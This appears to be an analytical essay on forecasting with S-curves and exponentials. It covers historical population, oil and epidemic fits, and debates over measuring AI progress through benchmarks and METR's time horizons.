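The right scale for fitting the curve depends on the measurement errors. Logarithms weight the readings properly when each has a similar percentage error, whereas raw values are better when every reading has the same absolute error, because the small early readings are then mostly noise. Percentage errors are more common for quantities that grow a hundredfold.

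Choosing the curve that fits the data most closely favors curves with more parameters. An exponential is a logistic with an infinite ceiling K, so the best logistic always fits at least as well as the best exponential, even if the true growth is exponential. Richards curves add another parameter and always fit at least as well as logistics. Statisticians correct for this by penalizing each parameter, but the penalty cannot help much when several shapes nearly coincide over the years observed.

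Growth curves that nearly agree on past data can give very different forecasts. Pflaumer's *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve* fitted several curves to American census counts from 1790 to 2010. The logistic, Gompertz, quadratic and cubic curves all came within 2% of the actual population in 2010. For 2100, the logistic curve forecasts 444 million people, the Gompertz 579 million, the quadratic 618 million and the cubic 656 million.

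Held-out testing is a fairer comparison because it counts only the errors on data that the fit did not use, so an extra parameter that merely follows the noise worsens the score. Sood et al. and Nagy et al. applied it to technologies. Pflaumer applied it to population, ending the fitting period in 1890, then 1900, and so on, and checking each set of forecasts against later censuses.

The method still needs the held-out years to include some of the bend. In the worked example, someone who fits years 0 and 1 and tests on year 2 must detect a 4.5% difference between the curves for the two ceilings. Someone who tests on year 5 will find the difference easily, but by then the lower curve has reached its inflection point and the forecast is no longer early. Results from overlapping periods are also not independent, since one unusual decade can make a whole run of forecasts look worse or better.

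### How accurate logistic fits are

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker tested how reliable S-curve fits are by running some 35,000 of them on simulated data with varying amounts of noise and lengths of history (Modis 1994, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*). As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence.

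With decent data up to the inflection point, a forecaster can expect to place a ceiling of 100 somewhere between 80 and 120. That is fairly accurate, but the forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling, K. The simulations also started from logistic curves, so they measure only the error that remains when the assumed shape is right. In the example with growth rates of 40% and 30%, assuming the wrong shape changed the estimate by a factor of three.

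Fitting programs also generally give ceilings that are too low, and noisier data make the bias worse, according to Modis (2007) in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He compensates by running several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling "within reason", which is usually the one that weights recent data most heavily. This remedy has little statistical theory behind it. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that the miss was within the error his tables predicted.

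A further bias may come from which fits people publish. If the last few readings happen to be low, the fitted curve has a definite ceiling and a recent inflection point. This gives people more to write about than a ceiling far above the data or no ceiling at all, which is what fitting produces when those readings happen to be high.

### Epidemics

Epidemiologists have tested this kind of forecast more often than anyone, because outbreaks are short and the counts come daily. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied Richards curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and reports that the method could detect turning points five to ten days after they had happened. New infections in the second wave began to fall on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the method estimated that the outbreak would total 223 cases by the end of that wave. Four more days of data raised the estimate to 271,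 and it settled at about 249 in early June.

For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimate of the final size, K, converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, t0. Outside knowledge could help earlier. Mosquitoes in Brazil become scarce from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. Fixing t0 at a plausible date stabilized the estimates of K, because the two no longer traded off against each other.

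Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, asked whether better data would solve the problem. They took the standard epidemic model, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and added a class of people in confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Before confinement, infections grow exponentially. Once it takes hold, growth slows and approaches a new exponential whose rate is

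(R0 p/(p + q) − 1) m

R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start, and m is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The curve bends downward whether the growth rate of infections turns negative or falls but stays positive. If it turns negative, infections peak and decline. If it stays positive, they keep growing more slowly until the virus runs out of people to infect.

Castro and colleagues ran a simulation with values typical of their fit to Spain: an R0 of about 20, a removal rate m of 0.021 a day, a confinement rate q of 0.062 and a release rate p of 0.007. Infections double every 1.7 days at first, then about once a month under confinement. The slowdown would look like a large improvement on a chart, but growth is still exponential. The epidemic would shrink if 0.3% of confined people went back into circulation each day instead of 0.7%. Although the simulated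 data had no noise or gaps, a fit to the growth phase gave a wide range of possible outcomes, and the epidemic came under control in 3% of them. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

A forecast based on the real Spanish case counts up to 29 March 2020 gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Even with three weeks of post-peak data, the estimated date when cases would drop below 1,000 had a range of about three months.

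Logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows but never stops. Either one would produce a ceiling if fitted to the simulated epidemic, because it can only represent a lasting slowdown as an approach to a ceiling. The same problem would arise, though from different causes, in a semiconductor industry whose research budget used to grow by 50% a year and now grows by 10%.

### The population of the United States

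The most famous ceiling that anyone has derived from a curve alone is 197 million Americans. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, had rediscovered Verhulst's equation without knowing of his work. In Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, they fitted it to the thirteen censuses from 1790 to 1910. With x as the number of years since 1780 and y the population in millions, the curve in its later notation was

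y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313x))

The inflection falls where the exponential term equals 1, at x = ln(67.32)/0.0313, or about 134, which corresponds to 1914. The last census in the fit had counted 92 million people, 47% of the estimated ceiling. The data were good and covered almost half of the curve, nearly matching the conditions in Debecker and Modis's rule.

Twenty years later, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecasts with three new censuses. The original curve was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They then fitted a new curve to all sixteen counts and got a lower ceiling of 184 million. Pflaumer's data allow a comparison with what happened next.

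| Year | Forecast from 1790–1910 data | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 data | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

All figures are in millions. The counts from 1950 onward include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.

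The 1920 forecast of the US population was very accurate for forty years, but it was 11% too low in 1960 and 34% too low in 2000. The population passed the forecast ceiling in the 1960s. Adding a 20% margin would have raised the ceiling to 237 million, which the population passed in the 1980s.

The refit is the more instructive failure because it used thirty more years of data and fitted the sixteen counts better, with a typical miss of 0.88 million against 1.37 million for the old curve, but gave worse forecasts for every later census in the table. American population growth was slow during the Depression of the 1930s, and the program could only fit that as the approach to a lower ceiling. Pearl and colleagues cautioned that they could not say which curve would forecast 1950 better, and that 1940 might be a minor fluctuation.

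Growth then picked up, from 7% in the 1930s to 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s. By Yule's test, the population no longer followed any simple logistic curve. Pearl and Reed had always said their forecast would hold only if no serious economic or social change intervened, and the baby boom arguably counts as one. But this condition makes the forecast hard to use, because a reader in 1920 could not know whether it would be met, and anyone can invoke it afterwards to excuse a miss.

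Fits to longer series give much higher ceilings. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* gives a ceiling of 443 million from a version of the logistic fitted to 1790–2000, and Pflaumer got 485 million with ten more years of data. His Gompertz ceilings vary widely, falling from 12 billion with data to 1890 to 411 million with data to 1950, then rising to 1.37 billion with data to 2010. The 1950 estimate had a standard error of only about 50 million, so an ordinary 95% interval would have run from roughly 310 to 510 million. Standard errors of this kind are calculated as if the curve's shape were correct, so they leave out the risk that it is wrong.

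### American oil

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, took his ceiling on total oil production from geologists' estimates of recoverable oil rather than from the production curve. A country cannot pump more oil than it has. The area under a plot of yearly production against time is the total amount produced, so the estimates fix that area in advance. The plot must also start and end at zero. Cumulative production follows an S-curve whose inflection point is the year of peak output.

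US production grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth then slowed, and the logarithmic plot bent away from a straight line. Annual figures show such a bend earlier than cumulative ones. If cumulative production x follows a logistic curve with initial growth rate r and ceiling K, the proportional growth rate of annual output is r(1 − 2x/K), which falls twice as fast as that of cumulative production and reaches zero when annual output peaks.

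By the start of 1956 the United States had produced about 52.5 billion barrels of oil. Hubbert assumed an eventual total of 150 billion, drew the curve by hand and found a peak in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion moved the peak only to about 1970. On a symmetric curve output peaks when half of the oil is gone, so the larger total adds 25 billion barrels before the peak, and the country was already producing 2.4 billion a year, with output rising. As in the logistic example, a large error in the ceiling changes the date only modestly.

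Production peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels a year. It then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion in 2008, and many people came to regard Hubbert as a prophet. His central estimate was five years too early, but he made it fourteen years before the peak, and it was still better than any of the population or epidemic fits because he had reserve estimates to work from.

Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019 (Deming, 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). By 2021 the country had produced a total of 239 billion barrels, well above Hubbert's higher figure, and was still producing. Deming concludes that the theory was flawed from the start. That seems too harsh for a forecast that held for half a century, but he identifies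 its weakness correctly.

Hubbert's ceiling was the amount of oil companies could extract with the methods of the 1950s, which recovered only about a third of what was in the ground. He knew this fraction would rise, but he expected it to rise slowly and soften the decline after the peak. For several decades that was a reasonable guess. His method could not represent a new technique that would open up rock he had not counted.

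Hubbert's own paper included evidence against assuming a single peak. Oil production in Illinois had peaked soon after 1905, when prospectors had found most of what surface geology could reveal, and then declined for about 25 years. Companies began exploring with seismographs in 1937, and by 1940 output had reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert explained this correctly and predicted a third cycle for the state. Yet he drew a single peak for the whole country, like that of Ohio, where production had declined steadily since the 1890s. In 2019 Ohio also passed its old record, producing more than 27 million barrels.

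## How the choice of measure shapes the curve

Forecasters who disagreed about the ceiling for population or oil still agreed on what to plot, because population is measured in people and oil in barrels. AI capability has no comparable unit, so the same progress can look like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the scale of the chart.

Suppose a system takes the same test every year, and its log-odds of success rise by 2 each time. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, the same quantity that Fisher and Pry plotted for market shares.

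| Year | Log-odds | Accuracy | Correct answers per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 55 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 403 |

The log-odds form a straight line. Accuracy follows a logistic curve with its inflection point in year 2, and the number of correct answers per mistake grows exponentially. In year 5 the system made about one-seventh as many mistakes as in year 4, but anyone who watches only the accuracy will think that progress had nearly stopped.

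A change of scale can make any series that keeps rising follow any other rising curve, by replacing each value with the height of that curve on the same date. Better systems still get higher numbers, but an S-curve can become an exponential, or an exponential an S-curve. A complete stop shows up on every scale, because two equally good systems always get the same number. Whether growth is slowing without stopping depends on the unit, so "AI follows an S-curve" is an incomplete claim until the speaker names the unit.

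### Tests that run out of room

Accuracy has to flatten near 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose through almost the whole range in fourteen months. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts it at about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, a figure also reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

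The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the launch set of 50 with a corrected set of 43, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Errors in the original set may have lowered the early scores. If we take both scores at face value, the log-odds rose from −2.9 to 3.7, but two points can't show whether the rise sped up or slowed. Later models can gain at most 2.4 percentage points, so a chart of Tier 4 scores will be nearly flat from now on even if mathematical ability keeps growing.

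ARC-AGI-3 gives a fuller series of scores. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 environments and every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The scores below are all from the semi-private games, which the organisers do not publish. All the runs used the organisers' own harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory.

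| 2026 | System | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | −5.3 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch figure used here; the first press reports gave 0.37%. Successive records added 7, 22 and 33 percentage points, which looks like acceleration. In log-odds the gains shrank from 2.8 to 1.6 to 1.4, but the first took more than three months and the last about six weeks, so they don't necessarily show a slowdown. In July, when the record was 7.8%, the newsletter writer Alberto extended the line in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. The forecast was bold at the time but was probably too cautious.

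The ARC-AGI-3 score measures how efficiently an AI completes levels compared with a human, not the share of games it solves. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, square the result and cap it at 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs four times as many actions as that player scores 6% for the level. If it halves its actions, it scores 25%, and if it halves them again, 100%. A third halving adds nothing because of the cap. Steady improvement in efficiency therefore produces a score that rises faster and faster, then abruptly stops rising.

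GPT-6 Astra has already used up much of that room. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Changing the harness can move the score as much as several months of progress. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the same semi-private games. The lower score came from its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from a harness that preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. A chart that runs from Opus 5's 30.2% to Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness.

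OpenAI had made a similar change to GPT-5.6 Sol in July, described in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol then scored 38.3%, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores may come from different games. Sol had previously scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Since 38.3% is about three times the first score and five times the second, OpenAI's "tripled" suggests that the 38.3% came from the public games.

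Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan its moves. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model. Opus 4.8's official score on the semi-private games was 1.5%. No one has independently verified the 99%, and the method reran games that went badly and kept the better result, though rerunning seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

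A score can also rise because developers train for the test. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Witness's creator thinks the pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

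### A scale without a top

The ECI avoids the ceiling of any one test because it compares each model's capability C with the difficulty D of many benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a new one 165, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Score on the old benchmark | Score on the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 5% |
| 160 | 95% | 27% |
| 170 | 99% | 73% |
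| 180 | 99.9% | 95% |

The old benchmark barely separates a model at 160 from one at 170, but the new one separates them by 46 percentage points. The fitting program links the two tests using models that have taken both, and calculates how much harder the new test is from how much worse those models do on it. If researchers keep writing harder tests, and enough models take both the old and the new ones, the scale can extend upwards without limit.

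The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary because the predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double the distances between them and halve the slopes.

A straight line on this scale can accompany exponential growth in the time horizon because the horizon enters METR's regression as a logarithm. Suppose a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time t that a human needs:

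D = a + b ln t

A model has an even chance of success when C = D. The task length at that point is its 50% horizon h, so

C = a + b ln h

Each doubling of h then adds the same amount, b ln 2, to C. If each doubling adds about five points, an index that gained 15 points a year would correspond to three doublings of the horizon a year. The derivation assumes a relation between difficulty and human time, which researchers can check.

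### Whether any scale is the right one

Gregory Lewis argues that no available scale measures general capability in equal units. A pupil who gets six out of ten questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it doesn't follow that she is 50% better. AI benchmarks have the same problem, and Lewis thinks the more elaborate scales move it without solving it.

In the ECI, the size of a gain in capability depends on the curve used to convert capability into scores. With the logistic curve, going from 95% to 99% on a benchmark takes 1.7 times as large a gain as going from 50% to 73%. With the cumulative normal curve, which psychometricians also use, it takes a gain 1.1 times as large. The data seldom favour one curve strongly, and the models rank in nearly the same order under both. Lewis argues that the distances between models depend largely on the modeller's choices,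 unlike their order, which comes from the data.

Lewis argues that the time horizon measures the task rather than the system, although it looks like a safer measure because hours are real units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single upgrade would have added more capability than all the earlier history of AI, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so that steady gains in AI ability look exponential when measured in hours.

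He also doubts that agreement between the horizon and the ECI is strong evidence of a change in the pace of progress. Both measures rely on easier tests for early models and harder, more discriminating tests for recent ones. If the newer tests stretch both scales in the same way, both curves could show the same bend even if the pace stayed constant.

The best reply is that most forecasts don't need a scale of general capability. For example, charting progress in hours, log-hours or index points doesn't change whether an AI system will complete half of a specified set of month-long software tasks by 2030. A forecaster can choose whichever scale gives the simplest description of past progress, then test that choice on new models. Thermometers developed in roughly this way. Mercury and alcohol expand a little differently, and physicists improved their instruments and their theory of heat together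 until they had a scale that did not depend on either liquid. Lewis accepts the precedent but doubts that AI researchers will arrive at a comparable scale.

The reply seems right about forecasts, but Lewis's objection still holds against both the claim that capability itself is growing exponentially and the claim that it is following an S-curve.

### From error rates to task length

Task length is a special case, because there is a simple way for it to grow exponentially while each step of the work improves less and less. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is p to the power n. The longest chain that the model completes with probability s is therefore

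H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At an error rate of 1% per step, the model has a 50% chance of finishing about 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that horizon to about 138 steps, though accuracy on a test of single steps would rise only from 99% to 99.5%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can create a false impression of slowing progress. Even if the horizon doubles at a steady rate, accuracy per step levels off as it nears 100%. Doubling the horizon from 64 steps to 128 requires accuracy to rise from 98.9% to 99.5%, while the next doubling requires a rise to only 99.7%.

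The horizon grows exponentially only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals. The table shows how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success for three error rates that start at 1.6% and fall in different ways.

| Period | Error rate halves each period | Error rate falls by 0.4 points each period | Error rate approaches a floor of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
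| 1 | 86 | 57 | 69 |
| 2 | 173 | 86 | 99 |
| 3 | 346 | 173 | 126 |
| 4 | 693 | no limit | 146 |

The left-hand series is exponential. The middle one is superexponential and becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero. The right-hand one is S-shaped, with a ceiling of 173 steps, because each period halves only the errors above the floor. Accuracy per step stays between 98.4% and 100% in all three, so single-step measurements would have to be very precise to tell them apart.

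Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the matching numbers. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the small ones already had near-perfect accuracy on a single step.

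Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. To find out why, the team edited the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more of a model's past answers were wrong, the more new errors it made. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Larger models handled long conversations better but were no less prone to it. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

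In a final test, the models had to add up many numbers in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. This difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step would let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

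Adding numbers is very different from software engineering, where an agent can choose among many actions and often has a chance to find and fix its mistakes. The experiment shows that small gains in reliability can produce large gains in the length of task a model can complete, but it doesn't show that they produced METR's trend.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps, which links it more closely to METR's data. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, its success rate has a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then always about a third as long. Halving the risk doubles both horizons, which would explain why METR found about the same doubling time for each.

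Ord no longer assumes a constant risk of failure. Success rates on long tasks are higher than that assumption predicts, and he now thinks the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same pattern. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 an hour and the other half a rate of 1 an hour. The average rate implied by the combined success curve is 0.45 for the first hour and 0.29 for the second. It falls because the easy half accounts for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks.

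Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish a model that has a 50% chance of passing every task from one that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the others. The first will pass two runs in a row a quarter of the time, and the second will do so half of the time. METR's data lean toward the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, where independent runs would have given about 60%.

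Zhao estimates from such runs that the risk in METR's first data set rises within tasks for all five leading models, contrary to Ord's later view. In the second data set, whether the risk rises depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that the apparent rise could instead mean that human time is a rough measure of difficulty. The constant-risk model remains a useful approximation, but nobody has yet shown that it describes how agents fail.

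### Horizons that become infinite

In the middle column of the table, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of ability. Something similar could happen in practice if an agent learned to notice and repair its mistakes as fast as it made them. Long tasks would then be no riskier than short ones, and if the agent's success rate stayed above 50% at every task length, its 50% horizon would be infinite. People often assume that skilled workers are already like this, since they finish projects that take years.

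METR's human testers were not. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to them as to the models and finds that their success rate fell to 50% at 98 minutes and to 22% at 16 hours. The essay therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as the human testers. If the AI's log-odds of success are a − b ln t and the humans' are a' − b' ln t, the two are equal when

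ln t = (a − a') / (b − b')

The slopes b and b' measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the AI does better on short tasks, so that a is greater than a', the crossing point goes to infinity as b falls to b'. This only requires the AI's success to decline at the same rate as people's, so the AI doesn't need to be perfectly reliable.

By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 4.5 hours and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 7 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, whose fitted curve had almost the same slope as the humans', had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Both curves put the chance of success close to zero at that length, so the model and the humans would both almost certainly fail tasks that long.

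The time horizon is also extremely sensitive to the human data. METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to persist with long tasks. If better-motivated people would have succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 36 minutes.

METR's ordinary 50% horizon would become infinite only if an AI's own slope reached zero, meaning that its success no longer fell with task length. Matching this human slope wouldn't be enough. The essay considers a zero slope unlikely, and its statistical comparison slightly favours an exponential for the ordinary horizon and strongly favours a hyperbolic curve for the human-relative one. Both results rest on few models and change depending on which are included. Even so, steady gains in reliability can make a horizon shoot upwards without a sudden jump in ability.

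### Human time and difficulty

METR's regression assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The link between the ECI and the horizon relies on the same assumption. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The spline could bend but not fall. All the systems shared one spline, so it describes the tasks rather than any particular system.

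Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows for similar results within families of related tasks and across repeated runs. They compared the methods by fitting each one several times, leaving out a different fifth of the 79 task families each time and testing the fit on those families. Both spline models beat the straight line on all twelve scoring measures. For most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the systems.

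The fitted relation is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that takes five. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

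This matters most for systems of the GPT-4 generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their estimates moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. In the flat region, a small gain in ability, or a small error in measuring it, shifts the horizon a long way. Growth there is therefore weak evidence of rapid progress, and the slope of that part of the chart may have little to do with the pace of AI development. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the splines gave nearly the same success curves.

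The overall trend survives, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge it. They also compared METR's horizons with the ability scores from their own fuller model, which are not converted into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is an exact match). Both come from the same test results, so the match doesn't independently confirm the trend. It does mean that the flat region isn't what makes METR's line straight, since fitted ability rises along nearly the same line.

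The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and the relation between task length and difficulty may not stay straight beyond that. If tasks of several days were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of one day, horizons would jump without much change in ability. If difficulty instead rose more steeply with length, horizon growth would slow even while ability kept improving at the same rate.

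## The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR's 2025 paper projected that AI systems would be able to complete month-long software tasks around 2029, assuming time horizons keep doubling at the same pace. Other researchers have since fitted different curves to much the same test results, and some of those curves never reach a month. The disagreement comes mostly from how the curves were fitted, and results from later AI models have settled part of it.

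### The exponential fit

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon on its release date and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. This interval is narrow compared with the uncertainty about any single model's horizon because the models share most of their errors. If the tasks are hard for their length, every model's horizon is underestimated, which lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

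The forecast depends far more on how quickly the time horizon doubles than on its current length. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, an estimate that Kwa and colleagues use as an example, they would take 4.8 years. If each doubling took twice as long, that would add another 4.8 years. If METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of two, that would add only one doubling, or 0.6 years. Even if critics are right that the tasks are too easy or too tidy, correcting for this would therefore change the date much less than a slowdown would.

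Evidence in early 2025 suggested faster growth. OpenAI's o3 lay further above the trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They also scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau.

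Kwa and colleagues' forecast has an 80% interval only about two years wide, because it leaves out the chance that the trend will change. They think most of the uncertainty comes from that chance and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. They write that limits on computing power could slow growth and that automated AI research could speed it up. Training models to act as agents could do either, since it might keep producing gains or might have given a single boost in 2024 and 2025.

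Ge and colleagues report that METR also fitted an S-curve and placed its inflection far in the future. They cite appendix D.1 of the METR paper, but in the paper's later version that appendix covers the classification of failed runs, and the main text refers readers to appendix H for curve fitting. The result is still plausible, because on a logarithmic scale a ceiling can only bend the trend line downwards. Since the latest models' time horizons lay above that line, a logistic curve fitted to the logarithms fits best with a ceiling so high that the bend falls outside the data.

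### An inflection in June 2025

Ge and colleagues published their preprint in February 2026, and it became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used METR's results for 15 models that were state of the art on release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They used least squares to fit a logistic curve to the time horizons in raw minutes, and found that its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

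They do not state the ceiling, which is twice the curve's level at the inflection. An approximate refit of their equation to METR's published horizons for the same models reproduces their average error and gives a level of about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June 2025. The ceiling is therefore about 207 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, had already reached 78% of it.

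This result reflected a real slowdown. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon doubled about every 135 days. It then grew only 18% in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At that pace, doubling would take more than a year.

The refitted curve matches the recent models well and the old ones very badly.

| Model | Released | METR's horizon | S-curve fitted to raw minutes |
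|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 to 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 129 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | 163 minutes |

The curve underestimates GPT-2's time horizon by a factor of more than 10,000, but this error barely affects a fit to raw minutes because the difference in minutes is tiny. The early part of the curve doubles about every three months, far faster than measured horizons grew before 2023.

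If GPT-2 has little to do with where AI is heading, the choice may be defensible, but the fit then depends on the last few readings, each of which is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. Three of the curves come from a second model, which multiplies a term for the base model by a term for reasoning. The last column below shows the square root of the error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss.

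| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-shaped | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

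The single S-curve has a much lower error in the table than the other curves, but it is the only one that was fitted by minimising that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They add that they scored every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's.

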